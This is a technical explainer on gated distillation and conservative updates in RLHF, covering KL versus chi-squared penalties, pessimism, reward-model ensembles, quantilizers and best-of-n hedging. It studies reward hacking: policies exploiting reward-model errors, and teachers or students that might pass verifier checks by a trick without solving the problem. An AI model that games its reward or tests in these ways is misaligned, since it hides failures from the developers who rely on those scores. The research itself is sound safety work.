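Gated distillation outscored ungated distillation in all six combinations of subject and student size, by 0.55 to 2.47 points. When one student learned all three subjects at once, the gate added 1.1 points at the smaller size and 0.95 at the larger. The clearest example was LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where the larger student scored 60.0 before training, 60.2 after ungated distillation and 64.0 with the gate, compared with 62.7 for its teacher.

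Some of the gain comes from learning from the verifier on rejected prompts rather than from keeping the teacher out. Comparing these students with others that skipped the rejected prompts separates the two effects. In mathematics, the smaller student scored 62.2 without a gate, 63.5 when it skipped rejected prompts and 64.7 when it used the verifier on them, so each effect contributed about half of the gain. The larger student scored 71.6, 71.7 and 72.3, so nearly all of its gain came from the verifier. But when the smaller student learned all three subjects at once, skipping did slightly better than using the verifier. As with the outcome filters, no control skipped prompts at random.

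### Passing the test but failing on the student's text

TGOPD tests whether the teacher can solve a problem from the start, not whether it can guide the student through text the student wrote. A teacher with 82% accuracy from scratch, like the one in the experiment with the 85 solutions, would pass the two-of-three test about 91% of the time. TGOPD would then use the teacher's guidance on each whole wrong solution, including the late parts from which that teacher seldom recovered. The recovery gap that Ma and colleagues measured points to the same weakness. Training their teacher on whole problems would have helped it pass such a gate but didn't improve the student.

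The gate can also reject a teacher that would have helped. A teacher may fail a long problem because of one difficult step and still correct the student's arithmetic elsewhere. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a teacher's failed answer doesn't make all its guidance on the student's text useless.

A more direct test would have the teacher continue from several points in each of the student's answers and check the results. With four answers, ten cuts in each and three continuations per cut, this takes 120 continuations per prompt instead of TGOPD's three attempts. TGOPD adds little training time because it runs while the teacher would otherwise be waiting for the student. In one comparison, it lengthened each training step by 5.9%. But in the smaller student's run, it raised the use of the teacher's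 processors from 9.8% to 78.9%, which leaves little idle time for the more direct test.

### What a strict gate throws away

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptance but rejects more good guidance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested different thresholds with five attempts per prompt and the smaller student. Scores on all three mathematics tests were highest when the gate required three passes. On HMMT, a university-run contest for school students, the score was 58.0 at that threshold, 54.3 without a gate and 52.0 when all five attempts had to pass. Requiring five passes would reject two-thirds of the prompts on which the teacher is right 80% of the time.

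Ai and colleagues measured the value of the rejected data more directly. They had an 8-billion-parameter teacher answer each problem once, and varied the weight of the student's training text on the problems the teacher got wrong. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 55.0% on three mathematics tests with that text at full weight, 55.5% without it, and 56.4% when all of it had the same reduced weight.

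The full method varies the weight between 0.15 and 0.35. It first trains a copy of the student only on problems the teacher solved, then checks whether this makes the student's stored text on the other problems more likely. Text that becomes consistently more likely gets a higher weight. The full method reached 57.1%. The differences are small, but they suggest that when a teacher fails, reducing its influence works better than removing it. One failed answer is also weak evidence, since a teacher with 80% accuracy fails one attempt in five.

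### Learners that drift to where the gate errs

The errors that pass a gate are disproportionately the kinds it is bad at detecting. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 errors, of which 900 are of a kind the gate blocks 95% of the time and 100 are of a kind it accepts 95% of the time. Then 45 of the first kind and 95 of the second get through, so about two-thirds of the errors that reach the student are of the kind the gate rarely catches. If those errors lead the student back to the same states, their share will grow.

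Repetitive loops are a likely example. Inside a loop, the teacher is confident and agrees with the student, so a confidence weight would be close to its maximum and a divergence gate would not hand control to the teacher. Low divergence also doesn't mean the student is good at the task. In one DTDD run, the share of rollouts in which the teacher took over fell from 88% to zero by update 150, but the student's accuracy was still only about 15% at update 200.

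Agreement among the tutor's answers can fail in a similar way when the learner influences its own questions. When Stein and colleagues let the model generate new questions during training, it averaged 29.8% on the public tests, compared with 35.4% with the fixed set. They suggest that the tutor's answers agreed on a mistake more often when the questions were unfamiliar.

The student's text can't affect TGOPD's decision, because the teacher's attempts start from the original problem. For the same reason, the gate misses the teacher's failures on the student's text. The verifier is also not fully independent of the teachers, since they were trained on verifier rewards. If a teacher had learned to pass the checks without solving the problem, the gate would accept that teacher. DiffGate has a similar weakness with students, because a student that passes the tests by a trick no longer receives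 the teacher's correction. Tiwari and colleagues saw no clear evidence of such tricks but did not search for them systematically.

### What the teacher adds when a verifier exists

A developer with a verifier could use it to train the student directly, without a teacher. The teachers in the TGOPD experiments were trained this way, starting from the same base models as the students and using only reinforcement learning. They averaged 0.9 and 1.4 points more than the gated students. Zhang, Sun and colleagues do not compare the two methods at equal compute, and speed is a main reason for using distillation. They cite an estimate that a student can reach its teacher's accuracy about ten times faster by distillation than by learning from a verifier. Distillation can also combine several specialists in one model, which separate reinforcement learning on each subject does not do.

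The teacher can also help when every attempt by the student fails. At the start of DiffGate's training, this happened on 32–36% of mathematics prompts and 14–35% of programming prompts. In mathematics such prompts soon became rare, which may be why DiffGate did not improve on the verifier there. With the smaller student, every attempt still failed on about 20% of programming prompts near the end of training. TGOPD makes less use of the teacher in these cases, because the student learns nothing from a prompt when the teacher fails its test and all the student's answers fail too.

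The verifier also rewards only what it tests. After verifier-only training on mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy on science questions fell from 27.5% to 14.3%, while DiffGate raised it to 39.2% and distillation alone to 36.7%. Training with the teacher also kept the student's solutions more varied. The chance that at least one of eight attempts at a programming problem succeeds was 61.4% with DiffGate and 55.7% with the verifier alone.

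For essays or advice, a developer usually has no verifier and so depends more on the teacher. A gate would then have to rely on confidence, agreement, divergence or the teacher's own judgement, and a shared or confident mistake can make these signals misleading.

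## How well do conservative updates protect the learner?

Developers can also leave the teacher's signal unchanged and restrict how far the learner moves in response to it. A *conservative update* limits the size of a training step, or scores unfamiliar answers pessimistically, so that the teacher's errors outside its training data do less damage.

### Small steps

Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate how good each action is and switch to the *greedy* policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that errors in the estimates often misdirect these updates. A full switch is also risky because a developer can measure the expected gain only on the states that the old policy visits, and the greedy policy may visit others.

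*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proposed conservative policy iteration, which changes the policy gradually. At each step, the new policy follows the greedy policy with a small probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise.

A bound for a task of $T$ steps shows why this helps. Let $G(s)$ be the change in expected total reward if the greedy policy chooses one action in state $s$ and the old policy acts from then on. Let $b$ be the largest size of $G$ in any state, and let $S$ be the average of $G$ over the states that the old policy reaches at each step, added up over all $T$ steps. Before step $t$, the new policy has taken a greedy action with probability at most $\alpha(t-1)$. If it hasn't, its states are distributed exactly as the old policy's are. If it has, using the old policy's average of $G$ in place of the true one introduces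 an error of at most $2b$. The new policy then takes a greedy action with probability $\alpha$, so the errors add up to at most $\sum_t 2b\alpha^2(t-1) \le b\alpha^2T^2$, and

$$\text{increase in reward} \;\ge\; \alpha S - b\,\alpha^2T^2.$$

The expected gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the possible loss to $\alpha^2$, so if $S$ is positive, a small enough step always improves the policy. But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. With $T=20$, $b=1$ and $S=2$, the best $\alpha$ is 0.0025, which guarantees a gain of 0.0025.

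*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) extends this kind of bound to any new policy by replacing $\alpha$ with a measure of its distance from the old one. In the practical version, each update maximises the estimated gain while keeping the average KL divergence from the current policy below a limit $\delta$. The policies within that limit form the *trust region*. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that the worst-case loss from such a step depends on $\delta$. PPO, which developers often use for RLHF, approximates the idea with less computation by clipping the size of its updates.

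These guarantees apply to the reward used in training. If a reward model supplies that reward, small steps ensure that the model's score rises, but the true reward may still fall. Even the score may not rise if the estimated gains contain large errors. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) warns that conservative policy iteration may fail to improve the policy in that case.

Small steps also do not limit the total distance. Suppose a policy writes a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, and each update multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.1. After 145 updates, the policy writes it half the time. The KL divergence between each policy and the one before it never exceeds about 0.0011, and these divergences add up to about 0.02, but the divergence between the last policy and the first is 6.2. Clipping the teacher's advantages in distillation has the same limitation,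 because it limits the size of each push but not the number of pushes in the same direction.

### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

To limit the total distance, RLHF penalises divergence from a fixed reference policy. Zhao explains that this keeps the policy close to the answers that trained the reward model, and to text that is known to be reasonable. The policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\hat r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

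The formula given earlier for the best policy follows from this objective. Write

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\hat r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

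The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales.

Suppose a bad answer has a reference probability of one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 10 and every other answer 0. At $\beta = 1$, the bad answer's weight is $10^{-6}\times e^{10} \approx 0.022$, compared with almost exactly 1 for all other answers combined, so the best policy writes it about 2.2% of the time. At $\beta = 0.5$, its weight is $10^{-6}\times e^{20} \approx 485$, and the best policy writes it 99.8% of the time. The even split is at $\beta \approx 0.72$. A developer who lowered the penalty gradually would see little sign of trouble until shortly before the bad answer became the most common output.

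The penalty is weak here because it grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. Always writing a one-in-a-million answer gives a divergence of 13.8. Always writing a one-in-a-billion answer, which is far less likely to appear in the reward model's training data, raises the divergence only to 20.7.

Higuchi and colleagues analyse the choice of $\beta$ in a simplified model of reward learning. Lowering $\beta$ gains more reward where the reward model is correct but also amplifies the model's errors, so only a limited range of values works well. That range shrinks when a flawed proxy helps determine which training examples count most.

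A policy can also keep the penalty low by changing only a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this argument about training that rewards a model when its final answer matches the most common one among its own samples. The usual per-token penalty is $\rho - \log\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. Raising the probability of three answer tokens from 1% to nearly 100% adds about 11 to the total penalty, while raising that of 500 reasoning tokens from 50% to nearly 100% adds about 97. The policy therefore incurs the smallest penalty for the reward by making its final answers agree and leaving its reasoning unchanged. Repetitive loops may also incur little penalty, because the reference policy would probably continue a loop once it had started. A weak penalty might then fail to prevent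 the collapses seen in distillation.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score a policy reached at a given KL divergence. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early.

### Heavy-tailed errors

How well a KL penalty protects the learner depends on how common extreme errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of values above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

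Suppose the proxy score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average score by about 15 points, at a divergence of 0.15 from the reference policy. A policy that produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers also gains about 15 points, but its divergence is only 0.0003. A policy can therefore get the same gain for almost no penalty by producing higher scores more rarely. If the probability instead falls as $e^{-t}$, the same construction gives a divergence of about 10, however high the scores are.

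Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, those policies are no better in the limit than the reference policy. The theorem does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the divergence penalty raises the true reward without limit if the proxy's error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

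To see which case applies in practice, they examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model were roughly normal, and so were the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. The chat model would almost never write this sequence. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

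These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, although a stronger search might find worse cases. That makes one route to failure less likely, but there are others. The gold score still fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true quality are not independent. For example, suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go mostly to mediocre answers, so beyond some point more optimisation stops improving quality.

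### The chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty should measure how far the reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. Let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[|\hat r - r|\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[w\,|\hat r - r|\bigr] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[(\hat r - r)^2\bigr]},$$

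by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last factor is the typical error on the reference policy's answers, which held-out data can measure. The other factor is a coverage coefficient like the $C$ in the coverage bound, but it uses an average ratio where $C$ uses the largest one. It is also a simple function of the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\bigl[(w-1)^2\bigr] = \tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]-1\bigr).$$

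A small KL divergence does not guarantee this. In the one-in-a-million example at $\beta = 1$, the KL divergence is only 0.19, but $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]$ is about 465, so the bound allows the typical error to grow more than twentyfold.

With a chi-squared penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\Bigl\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Bigr\},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now grows in a straight line with its score instead of exponentially. If scores range over an interval of length $R$, training can multiply a probability by at most about $1+R/\beta$, compared with as much as $e^{R/\beta}$ under KL. The bad answer with the mistaken score of 10 gets 0.0011% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.0021% at $\beta = 0.5$.

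Strengthening a KL penalty doesn't protect the policy as well as switching to a chi-squared penalty, as an example adapted from Huang, Zhan and colleagues shows. A reference policy writes a decent answer half the time, with a true reward of 0.5, and worthless answers almost all the rest of the time. One answer in 2,000 is excellent, with a true reward of 1, and another one in 2,000 is bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model's training data include neither, and it happens to swap their rewards. At $\beta = 0.05$, a KL penalty puts 96% of the probability on the bad answer and 4% on the decent one. A chi-squared penalty puts 0.6% on the bad answer and 99.4% on the decent one, so the policy still improves a great deal over the reference. The KL penalty's best setting, near $\beta = 0.15$, puts 94% on the decent answer, while the chi-squared penalty puts at least 99% on it for every $\beta$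 from 0.05 to 0.25.

For language models, they built the penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta\log w$ as the policy's implied reward for an answer, while their method, χPO, uses $\beta(w+\log w)$, which corresponds to combining a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. They prove that χPO competes with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Maximising a reward model's score alone has no such guarantee.

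They tested both methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter policy. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's summary to a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
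| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting (first row), the two methods perform equally well within the margin of error. A poor choice of $\beta$ or too much training does much less harm with χPO, partly because the same $\beta$ keeps a χPO policy closer to its reference. χPO still got worse with four passes at the higher $\beta$, so the penalty did not remove overoptimisation entirely.

### Pessimism

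The chi-squared penalty is one form of *pessimism*, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner has only a fixed dataset. Much of that field uses an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target, which is the immediate reward plus the highest value of $Q$ in the next state. Suppose that in the next state the dataset contains one action, correctly valued at 1, and the network values an untried action at 5. The target then uses the 5, the error spreads back to earlier states, and the learned policy heads for the untried action. An online learner could correct the estimate by trying the action, but an offline learner cannot. Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup named this problem *extrapolation error* in 2019.

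*Conservative Q-learning*, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions that are missing from the data. For a dataset $D$, it minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,Q(s,a)\Bigr] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. The logarithm is close to the highest value in the state, so the first term is large when an action outside the data looks better than those in it. With the values of 5 and 1, the term is about 4.0, and each training step lowers the 5 and raises the 1 with equal force. The second term keeps the known action close to its target, but nothing holds the untried action up.

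Why should underestimating be safer than overestimating? Suppose that for every answer a developer knows a limit $u(y)$ on the reward model's error, and the learner maximises $\hat r(y) - u(y)$ instead of $\hat r(y)$. Let $\hat y$ be the answer it chooses and $y^*$ the best one. Since $\hat r - u$ never exceeds the true reward,

$$r(y^*) - r(\hat y) \;\le\; r(y^*) - \bigl[\hat r(\hat y)-u(\hat y)\bigr] \;\le\; r(y^*) - \bigl[\hat r(y^*)-u(y^*)\bigr] \;\le\; 2u(y^*).$$

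The regret depends only on how uncertain the reward model is about the best answer. The model can be very wrong about other answers, as long as $u$ is large enough for them. The earlier reward model, for example, gave a score of 2 to a worthless answer that repeats a single phrase. If $u$ is 2 for that answer, its pessimistic score is 0, and the learner prefers the careful answer.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

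For a neural network, nobody knows $u$. A common substitute is to train several reward models from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. A developer can then optimise the lowest score, or the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are cases or approximations of one formula,

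$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr],$$

where the average is over the models in the ensemble and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. As $\beta$ grows, $\tilde r$ approaches the average score, and as it shrinks, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Suppose four models all give one answer a score of 2, and give another answer 5, 5, 5 and −3. The second answer has the higher average, 3. At $\beta = 10$ its pessimistic score is 2.3, so it still wins. At $\beta = 1$ its pessimistic score is −1.6, and the answer on which the models agree wins.

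In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested ensembles using Gao and colleagues' gold-model method, and added noise to the labels. Pessimistic scoring almost eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-$n$ sampling. In reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported less encouraging results the same year, in a paper subtitled *Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single models. But the policies still produced answers that every member overrated. If all the models learn from the same comparisons that apologies are a good sign, they will all give a high score to an answer full of apologies, and measuring their disagreement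 will not reveal any uncertainty. Using agreement among a teacher's sampled answers as a gate has the same weakness.

### Limits on selection

A developer can also be conservative without changing the policy's parameters, by restricting how it selects among sampled answers. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers* in 2016. Instead of choosing the answer with the highest score, a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference policy's answers. No answer can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $h(y)$ is the harm an answer does, and is never negative, then

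$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[h] \;\le\; \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[h].$$

This is the coverage bound with $C = 1/q$, and it holds however wrong the scores are. Ordinary best-of-$n$ is also limited, since it can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely. The table applies these rules to the bad answer, which has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken score of 10.

| Rule | How often the policy gives the bad answer |
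|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 2.2% |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 99.8% |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 0.0011% |
| Chi-squared penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.0021% |
| Best of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 0.01% |

The settings differ in other ways. For example, when the scores are right, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% may gain much less than best-of-1,000.

In best-of-$n$, drawing more samples makes it more likely that they include a good answer, but also that they include a badly overrated one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate these effects with a method that draws many samples but selects among them according to the chi-squared formula. Extra samples then improve the approximation to a fixed, cautious policy, and $\beta$ alone sets how cautious it is. Approximating this chi-squared optimum takes on the order of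 $R/\beta$ samples, whereas approximating the KL optimum by sampling takes on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$, or about 22,000 when $R/\beta = 10$.

They compared the two rules using up to 8,192 answers per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The margins of error are about 1 point.

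| Reward model | Best-of-$n$ | Chi-squared selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The cautious method prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the better ones. On two harder sets of questions, most differences were within the margin of error. The cautious method also had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers chose its best $\beta$ but did not let best-of-$n$ use fewer samples.

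In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tune the strength of selection directly, which they call hedging. In one version, soft best-of-$n$, the program picks one of $n$ answers, each with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the answer's score. At $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the scores, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-$n$. Their HedgeTune procedure finds the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. It needs true scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge.

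HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.10 for a single answer, 0.17 for best-of-4, 0.03 for best-of-20 and 0.63 for best-of-1,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is probably the usual case.

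In a test with a gold reward model, the researchers trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, hedging kept the true reward near its peak. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the proxy.

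### What caution costs

A penalty based on distance cannot distinguish a mistaken score from a correct one, so it holds back rare good answers as well as rare bad ones that were scored too highly. If the one-in-a-million answer really deserved its 10, the chi-squared penalty at $\beta = 1$ would still hold its probability to 0.0011%.

No cleverer method can avoid this using the same information. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any way of selecting answers, there are cases in which the regret is at least

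$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers and $C^*$, which must be at least 16, limits the coverage coefficient of the policy to be matched. With a typical error of 0.01 and a coefficient of 10,000, the regret can be 0.25 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Pessimism reaches this limit up to a constant factor. To do better, a developer needs new labels or a better teacher.

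Limiting the reward itself also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward rules out their catastrophic case, but a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

In language models, the choice of $\beta$ involves a trade-off between preventing overoptimisation and allowing useful changes. *ARMOR* (2026) tested KL penalties at the stage of training where overoptimisation begins. It concludes that an extreme penalty, with $\beta = 1$, acts uniformly on every departure from the reference policy, so it restrains useful changes along with harmful ones. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule also lost some reward in return for safety.

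Conservative updates also do little to prevent mistakes that the reference policy already makes often. The untrained robot in the drawer experiment opened the wrong drawer in 14% of episodes. A rule that let no outcome become more than three times as likely would still allow this mistake in 42% of episodes. The learned reward scored the mistake above the average episode, so even a policy heavily penalised for departing from the reference would make it slightly more often.

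Developers can allow more improvement by updating the reference. *ARMOR* used the best model so far as its reference, and Ackermann and colleagues used the latest policy. But each update lets the policy move further from where it started, and a series of short moves can end as far away as the 145 small steps did. Whether that is safe depends on how the developer decides that a new reference is better than the old one. If the developer uses the reward model to decide, the reward model's errors carry over into the new reference, and the penalty then keeps the learner close to them.
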